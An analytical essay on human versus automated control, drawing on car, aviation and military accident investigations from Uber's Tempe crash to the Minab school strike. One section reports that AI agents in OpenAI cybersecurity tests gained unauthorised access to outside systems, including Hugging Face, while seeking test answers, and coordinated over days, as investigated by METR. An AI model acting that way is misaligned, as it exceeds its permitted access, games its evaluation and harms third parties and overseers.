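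The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' misuse of the system seemed to have played a part. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. The illustrative driver in the handover calculation needed five seconds to respond, so many of these drivers would have had enough time if they had been watching.

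Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect this even of professionals. In 2018, an Uber test car with a paid safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. However, investigators see the crashes and not the many times a driver took over and prevented one, so we can use NHTSA's findings to learn how supervision fails, but not to estimate how often it does.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Despite its name, this was a Level 2 system, which meant the driver had to watch it.

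Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. These rides are supervised automation, so their crashes and miles shouldn't be combined with those of cars with nobody on board to intervene. To evaluate any such service as the IIHS evaluated Waymo, researchers would need its mileage by place and type of operation, and crash reports that the company hasn't blacked out.

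Waymo's cars have more sensors and far more capable software than a family car, and they drive on different roads, so comparing their results with the Level 2 results can't isolate the effect of the human supervisor. A better test would compare the same car with and without a supervisor. Waymo runs its cars both ways, and the IIHS found 64 reportable crashes in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. But the company publishes mileage only for the driverless cars, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones. Even with that mileage, we would have to allow for test drivers being sent out with newer software or to unfamiliar places.

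### A warning or the brakes

Emergency braking offers a cleaner comparison between a machine that informs and one that acts. Some cars only warn the driver of a likely collision, and others also brake by themselves. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared their police-reported crashes with those of similar cars that had neither:

| Equipment | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
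|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The warning helped, and letting the car act on it roughly doubled the benefit, probably because drivers take time to react. The comparison was not randomised, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully, but that would affect both rows. A 2025 study of newer cars by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, found that braking systems had improved, with a 46 per cent reduction for 2015–2017 models and a 52 per cent reduction for 2021–2023 models.

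The benefit is limited to one kind of crash, which makes up about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo's safety page. Halving these crashes therefore prevents about an eighth of the total. The system works partly because its task is narrow. The driver is already driving, so the system doesn't depend on someone who has been watching a machine for hours. It acts for only a moment, so the driver has no long stretch in which to lose attention or skill.

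Level 2 systems usually come in cars that already have emergency braking. The IIHS's finding therefore suggests that the steering and speed control add little safety beyond what emergency braking provides, though many drivers find them convenient.

### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

A system on the American F-16 fighter works on the same principle at ten times the speed. F-16 pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes and claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of them.

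An earlier system only warned the pilot. SOFREP recalls that it usually did so late or very low, and that it gave false alarms. A warning is also useless to someone who is unconscious. The newer system, Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting in September 2014, takes over:

1. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground below, which it draws from a terrain map stored on board.
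2. If it recognises that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control and pulls up.
3. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it, as Defence Blog explains.

According to Air Combat Command, one of the Air Force's design rules is that the system should activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them would be dangerous in combat, and they would probably learn to override it, as doctors learn to dismiss drug alerts. The drawback is that the system acts very late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's first save pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

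AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes another case, in which a pilot on a training flight blacked out in an 8.1g turn at about 17,000 feet. The aircraft dived under full power for about twenty seconds. When the system activated, the jet was at 8,760 feet, flying at 652 knots with its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon. It was losing about 270 metres of height a second and would otherwise have hit the ground in at most ten seconds.

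The pilot is formally on the loop because the override is always available, but an unconscious pilot can't use it. The handover also runs in the opposite direction from that in a Level 2 car. The machine takes control for a few seconds from a person who has failed, then gives it back. Popular Science reports two rescues in 2020 in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

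The official count of rescues has risen over the years, and the highest figure comes from the manufacturer. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, as one aircraft had two people aboard. The numbers are small and there was no comparison group, but they are more convincing than most counts of this kind because a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The cases where the pilot was awake are less certain, since some of those pilots might have pulled up in time. A full assessment would also include how often the system has taken over when it shouldn't have, and how often pilots have overridden it when it was right.

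## Civilian accident investigations

Counts of crashes and rescues can show how well an arrangement works, but they rarely show why. Accident investigations are better at that. Investigators can use flight recorders, videos and computer logs to reconstruct an accident almost second by second, trace its causes and find the points where someone could have prevented it. They can't work out how often the same arrangement prevents accidents, because nobody investigates when a driver looks up in time to avoid a crash.

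In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before. Reconstructing one crash can't show how many accidents, if any, the drivers prevented on those trips. One death is also too little evidence to judge whether automated cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones, since 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and the NTSB links most of those deaths directly to human error.

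### The test driver in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, which steered, accelerated and braked by itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | The machine | The driver |
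|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Could now see her on a straight road |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle that isn't moving | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | |
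| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had detected her in plenty of time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though it trained its drivers to expect them.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound the alarm and slow gently. This is a strange rule, since a slower impact gives a pedestrian a better chance of surviving. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. At the braking rate the police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so immediate full braking might just have saved her, although brakes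 take a moment to reach full force.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle had similar results. With it disabled, the driver was the only safeguard left. Uber had removed the second employee from each car about five months before the crash. The company had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

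Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking, which seems slightly low. The investigators appear to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one at full speed. Based on their distances, she had about 2.6 to 4.2 seconds, which is enough for someone already watching the road.

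The NTSB found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. But it also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber should have expected the driver's inattention.

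Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her case looks like a moral crumple zone, though not a pure one, because she had time to act and chose to watch her phone.

The crash is strong evidence against relying on one bored, unmonitored driver as a safeguard. It does little to support removing the driver, though, because the software would still have hit Herzberg, and an attentive driver would probably have stopped.

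### Air France 447

Pilots are far better trained than test drivers, and the pilots of Air France flight 447 weren't distracted. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot was in control at 35,000 feet, with two copilots in their seats and the captain away resting.

According to the French accident investigation agency BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The disconnection warning was the copilots' first notice of the handover.

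The aircraft could still fly. Its engines and control surfaces responded normally, and the speed on the left display was correct again after 29 seconds. The pilots were supposed to keep control with basic flying skills, recognise the loss of airspeed readings and, if necessary, set a safe pitch and thrust. Instead, the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed, and a continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the handover. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose, but the copilot mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

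The pilots lacked some of the information they needed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but no message clearly showed that the speed readings differed, and no instrument showed the angle of the air on the wings. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays kept disappearing and returning, and may have led them to think their actions were right.

The stall warning was also misleading. The software ignored the angle-of-attack sensors when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, as if he had made things worse.

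The copilots had about 6,500 and 2,900 flying hours, but neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. This is very close to Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice people need for taking over. The BEA also points out that safety planners assume a surprised crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure, and that the later steps are useless if the crew fails at the first.

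The same report has rare evidence about handovers that ended well. The BEA compared crews' accounts of seventeen events similar to flight 447. These crews evidently survived, even though they had rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Pilots therefore seem to have coped with such handovers repeatedly, which the flight 447 accident alone would not show. We can't calculate a success rate from these seventeen events because we don't know how many others went unreported.

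Because these crews had coped, the aviation industry was slow to notice that they weren't using the procedure. It did know about the icing, and Air France had begun replacing the probes with a newer model. Its first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May, two days before the crash.

### Software the pilots didn't know about

The Airbus's computers returned control to the pilots when the plane's sensors disagreed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one piece of software relied on a single sensor and kept activating when that sensor was wrong.

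The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some rare conditions. The pilot James Albright (2019) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to correct the problem without having to apply for a new type certificate or require more pilot training. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. According to KNKT's summary of the Indonesian investigation, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), MCAS took data only from this sensor, and Boeing hadn't disclosed the system. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots eventually lost control. All 189 people on board died.

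The pilots were flying the aircraft and in principle could have countered MCAS. Boeing had assumed, in line with American guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, but these pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing hadn't examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated in error. Three seconds may be enough to react to a movement of the controls, but it is little time to work out that the cause is a system the pilots have never heard of.

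The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, and that crew landed it, so people could sometimes rescue an aircraft from this fault. But as with the iced probes, the successful rescue helped to hide a dangerous weakness. The crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, nobody fixed the problem, and the next crew took off with it.

In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 became the second MAX to crash after MCAS acted on false sensor data, and 157 people died. Pilots had heard of MCAS by then, so ignorance of it can't fully explain both crashes. Operators need to know that a system exists, but they also need to recognise its failure and have time to correct it.

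MCAS and the F-16's ground-avoidance system both intervene automatically, but F-16 pilots know about theirs. The MAX crashes are therefore better evidence against hidden automation that relies on one source of data than against automatic intervention in general.

### Two orders at Überlingen

Unlike Lion Air's pilots, who struggled against a machine that was wrong, the crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner went against one that was right on the night of 1 July 2002. The airliner collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation agency BFU, records 71 deaths.

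Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision warning system that works as follows:

1. Each aircraft's equipment detects the other and estimates whether they are about to collide.
2. The two sets exchange signals, so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.
3. The pilots carry out the orders, since TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft.

The pilots were therefore in the loop, but a Swiss controller on the ground was also giving orders. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, according to the Aviation Safety Network. His main telephone line was out of order, and he was busy trying to reach another airport on the reserve line. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he should have acted at least 90 seconds before the collision but gave his first instruction only 44 seconds before.

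The controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, its collision avoidance system (TCAS) ordered a climb, and the 757's TCAS ordered a descent. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the climb order, but they followed the controller. The 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster.

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. The Tupolev could have descended beneath a 757 that stayed level, or climbed above one that was descending. Overriding a system like TCAS is especially dangerous because it depends on both crews obeying. A pilot may have good reasons to trust the controller, but can't know that the other pilot is doing the same.

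The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether an order from TCAS or the controller took priority. American rules gave priority to TCAS, but the international rules at the time did not cover the question (Albright, 2012). The BFU's *Investigation Report* criticises the manufacturer's guide for calling TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the only response the design allows to a TCAS order is to follow it.

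Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in almost identical circumstances. That near miss exposed the problem before anyone died, but it wasn't enough to settle the rules. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

A clear rule helps, but crews don't always follow it. In 2011 two aircraft came dangerously close near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, a crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions.

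The causes investigators find also depend on what they look for. The BFU concentrated on how crews should respond to conflicting orders. A further analysis, *Final Report*, extended the work to what influenced the controller's dealings with the crews and with neighbouring control centres. Both approaches are reasonable, but they lead to different remedies. Clearer rules for pilots would not have fixed the telephone, and a second controller might have separated the aircraft before TCAS had to act.

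### AI agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, during tests of their cybersecurity skills, AI agents built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, although Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test and not trying to cause damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, found that the agents had coordinated over several days. Uber's car failed to avoid a pedestrian, but these agents went beyond their task, so making such software more capable could make the problem worse. People also had much more than a few seconds to notice, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before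 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. METR's investigation was more limited than those of the air crashes, with three outsiders working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which they can't learn from a record of the agents' actions alone.

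### Who was supposed to be in control?

The cases involve different kinds of failure:

| Case | Who had control | What people could know, and in what time | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Machine, with a driver watching | Pedestrian visible for about 4 seconds, alarm only in the last 0.2 | Token supervision |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot, then the copilots | Confusing displays, and under a minute before the stall warning became continuous | Sudden handover |
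| Lion Air 610 | Pilots, with software also moving the controls | Nothing about the software, and an assumed 3 seconds to respond | Hidden automation |
| Überlingen | Pilots, with orders from a controller and a machine | Two opposite orders, within 44 seconds | Unclear priority |
| AI agents, 2026 | Machine, with nobody approving each action | Warning signs over weeks | Machine exceeded its task |

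A supporter of human control could cite Lion Air and a supporter of autonomy could cite Überlingen, but neither always following the automation nor always putting the pilots' judgement first would have worked in both accidents. Always following the automation would probably have saved the people over Überlingen, but it would have required Lion Air's pilots to let MCAS push the nose down. Putting the pilots' judgement first would have allowed Lion Air's pilots to resist MCAS, but it would also have allowed the Tupolev's crew to reject the automated instruction that would have saved them.

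The accidents are clearer evidence against control that exists mainly on paper. The pilots in the three air cases had the formal power to prevent the accident, but their equipment, training or rules left them unsure what was happening or whom to obey. Vasquez had a clear view and enough time, but Uber gave her a job that people do badly and then rarely checked that she was doing it. In the AI case, OpenAI could intervene, but this helped little while it was missing the signs that it should.

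This doesn't show that a well-designed system of either kind would be safe, since attentive test drivers and automatic brakes with good sensors still make mistakes. We also can't compare the two approaches by adding up the deaths, because these are famous accidents, not a random sample of flights and car journeys.

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash also strengthened both human supervision and the car's power to act alone, and any one of them might have saved Herzberg. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car and used a camera to alert drivers who looked away. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed its own software to keep track of where an object had been and, later, to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

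## Military investigations and battlefield records

Armed forces usually investigate their own mistakes and decide how much to publish, so their records are less detailed than civil accident reports and harder to check. Three investigated failures are still worth comparing. In 1988, the crew of an American warship misread correct data. In 2003, software in American missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. In 2026, American planners struck a school that their database listed as a military site.

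### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The captain authorised the shot, so he was in the loop. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and believed an F-14 fighter was coming to attack the ship.

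Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave the public a description that fitted a fighter. Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, reached very different conclusions, which the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares with Crowe's:

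| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it |

The crew's error seems to have started with a transponder, the device that answers radar signals with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The crew remembered a Mode II reply, but Snopes notes that every console showed Mode III and none showed Mode II. Fogarty thought an operator had probably left his equipment trained on the runway after the airliner took off, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, crew members began reporting that it was descending, even though Aegis showed it climbing. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

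The display made the mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number, and an operator had to remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. His crew sent seven warnings on emergency frequencies but didn't try the air traffic control frequencies, which an airline pilot was most likely to answer. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had a similar radar picture and judged the aircraft harmless, though his ship wasn't in a gun battle.

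The case is better evidence for a display that makes a climb obvious, and for assigning someone to question the first identification, than for letting Aegis make the decision. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but that is only the first of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. In an automatic mode it would have applied rules written beforehand, and an aircraft that flew towards a warship and did not respond to seven warnings might have met them.

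Fogarty declined to blame the captain and crew, and the Defense Secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn when he approved the report. From Elish's "moral crumple zone," we would expect the operators to be blamed. A force that investigates itself may have reasons to protect its operators as well as its equipment.

### Patriot batteries that fired on their own side

A Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground and can do so automatically. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot also wrongly tracked another American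 fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) reconstructed the loss of its aircraft, a Tornado returning to base in Kuwait:

1. The Tornado's identification equipment gave no reply when the battery queried it, probably because of a power failure.
2. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them.
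3. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't easily compare their screen with the wider picture of allied flights.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They thought the missile was coming for them, and fired in self-defence.

The crew had completed their training, but it concentrated on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They were in the loop, but with little time, one source of information and little preparation for doubting it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed civilians, so their results don't show whether serving soldiers would be more sceptical of a machine, but this crew evidently weren't sceptical enough.

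The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reports from the summary that the board thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had more say in choosing targets. Identification systems had also performed poorly, and the batteries couldn't combine their own radar data with that from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling these problems "not exactly a surprise" and says it was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed them.

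The Defense Science Board also noted the large number of friendly aircraft. The allies flew about 41,000 sorties, compared with nine ballistic missiles. If the software had a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of all alarms would then be false, and a crew that fired on every alarm would kill friendly pilots.

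A crew that often holds its fire may make the opposite mistake and let through a real missile aimed at a camp full of soldiers. This makes the Patriot a harder case for human control than a hospital where rejecting a correct output only causes a delay. Both kinds of mistake can kill, and the crew has to decide within a minute whether to fire.

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the software couldn't fire by itself. On 2 April another false track appeared, and an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer hadn't told anyone to shoot, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. It killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. If Scharre is right, the safeguard depended on everyone remembering that a battery in automatic mode could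 fire as soon as its launchers were ready.

The board's remedy of more human control makes sense for the second shooting, but it is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, wrongly, and needed a working link to other units more than a bigger role.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not released it. Most of what we know about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. Their account, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, describes several failures that added up:

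- **Old intelligence.** The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main military database still listed it that way. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
- **A lost warning.** In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database used for targeting.
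- **Compressed planning.** The administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This left less time to settle on each one.
- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which ran the attack, went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.
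- **Reliance on software.** Some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan attacks. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets by importance. Staff once spent hours working on target lists, but with Maven the work took several minutes.

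In the Minab school strike, the software didn't approve the target or fire the missiles. The usual reviews came after Maven, and under American doctrine these involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. This was augmented intelligence with many humans in the loop, and it failed as theory predicts when the reviewers and the machine rely on the same bad data.

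The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier newspaper report that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which didn't show the school. But images from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than that, or someone looked at a school and didn't recognise it. Newer images would fix the first problem, but they wouldn't help someone who had already decided what the building was.

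#### Human error or reliance on AI?

Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing shows its software caused the mistake, and that it wasn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. That may settle who broke a contract, but it is dangerous for everyone to expect a safety check that doesn't exist, regardless of who was meant to build it. Bloomberg couldn't establish why the staff expected Maven to provide this check.

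The first accounts blamed people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises a March *New York Times* report on preliminary findings that traced the strike to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators reportedly called it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", a description that Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) quotes and criticises. Former officials also told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame.

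The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people failed to update the record and also trusted software to notice. Calling this human error is accurate but not very useful, because it leaves out why the staff thought somebody, or something, had already checked. The Minab findings should also be treated with caution, since they are still anonymous summaries of a document that outsiders cannot read, and Crowe's first account of the *Vincennes* was wrong in most of its details.

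#### What has come out since September

In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They thought the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times notes that their report isn't binding.

In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the inquiry until after the elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release. The findings were still secret in the last week of November, after the 3 November elections, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) and ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper,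 head of Central Command, linked the explosion to an American attack when he testified in May, but the United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility.

The death toll has also changed. Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* in March that at least 175 people had died, while Livingstone gives at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg's figure is more than 150, including at least 123 children. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* still uses 168 but adds that the local prosecutor later counted 156. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) has the same total from reporters who interviewed witnesses. ABC Color breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The later counts are probably better because they are itemised. (Völkerrechtsblog's figure of at least 165 dead schoolgirls can't be right if they are,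 since 73 of the 120 pupils were boys.)

### How long would it take to check 1,000 targets?

If one person spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the job takes about 167 hours. A team of ten working eight-hour days could finish in about two days. Cutting the team to one person would extend that to about 21 days. If five specialists each have to spend ten minutes on every target, the total rises to about 833 hours.

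This calculation only illustrates the burden. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the real targets, because the military had prepared many of them long before the war and could have reviewed those without hurry. But old files can be out of date, as the school shows, so a target that someone checked carefully in 2015 still needs to be checked again in 2026.

The load continued after the first day. O'Connor reports that strikes had hit 13,000 targets within a month. At ten minutes each, those targets would take about 2,170 hours, enough to occupy nine people for eight hours every day that month.

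To save the school, the reviewers would probably have needed information from outside the database, not ten more minutes with it. That information was easy to find. The school had a website and was active on social media, and journalists identified it from public sources. Searching for the name of the place for two minutes might have done more good than rereading the file for an hour. The civilian-protection team existed partly to check targets in this way, although officials aren't sure that it would have raised the alarm.

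Central Command has since changed its procedures along these lines. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Staff also use more public information. One person told Bloomberg that the new checks have already caught some anomalies. The checks are an improvement if they use independent data, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. Reviewers may also become less careful now that the software does the checking some of them wrongly thought it already did.

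### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The argument about Israel's Lavender system also depends on what human approval involved. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the system in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described software that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

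According to these officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's output, found it about 90 per cent accurate, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denied most of this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful.

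Both sides therefore agree that a person approved each strike, but disagree about whether that person really checked the target. Both accounts describe a human in the loop, by the definitions used for civilian systems. But if the officers are right, the system chose whom to attack with close to full autonomy. Checking the target's sex can catch a woman misidentified as a fighter, but not a fighter's male relative or neighbour, or a man who had been given the fighter's old phone.

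Approving 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it. That isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and the 90 per cent accuracy figure comes from anonymous officers describing a sample we can't see.

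The army could largely settle the dispute by letting outsiders inspect its logs, which would show how long officers took to approve each name and what share they rejected. Without those records, we have consistent accounts from six anonymous officers and a denial from an institution with an obvious interest in the answer. The officers' account seems to me more detailed than the denial, though that doesn't prove it is true.

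### Guns that fire by themselves

Some defensive weapons have had automatic modes for decades. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many American and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. When the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for incoming objects, tracks them and opens fire without waiting for approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst would usually be too late.

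The Phalanx gun has bounded autonomy. People decide when to switch it on, it reacts only to objects that move like a threat, and its short range limits whom it can hurt. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, it acts for a few seconds on one narrow task. American officials told CNN that in January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

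The limits don't prevent every accident. In 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, but investigators blamed an officer who gave the order to fire too early. The aircraft's crew ejected and survived.

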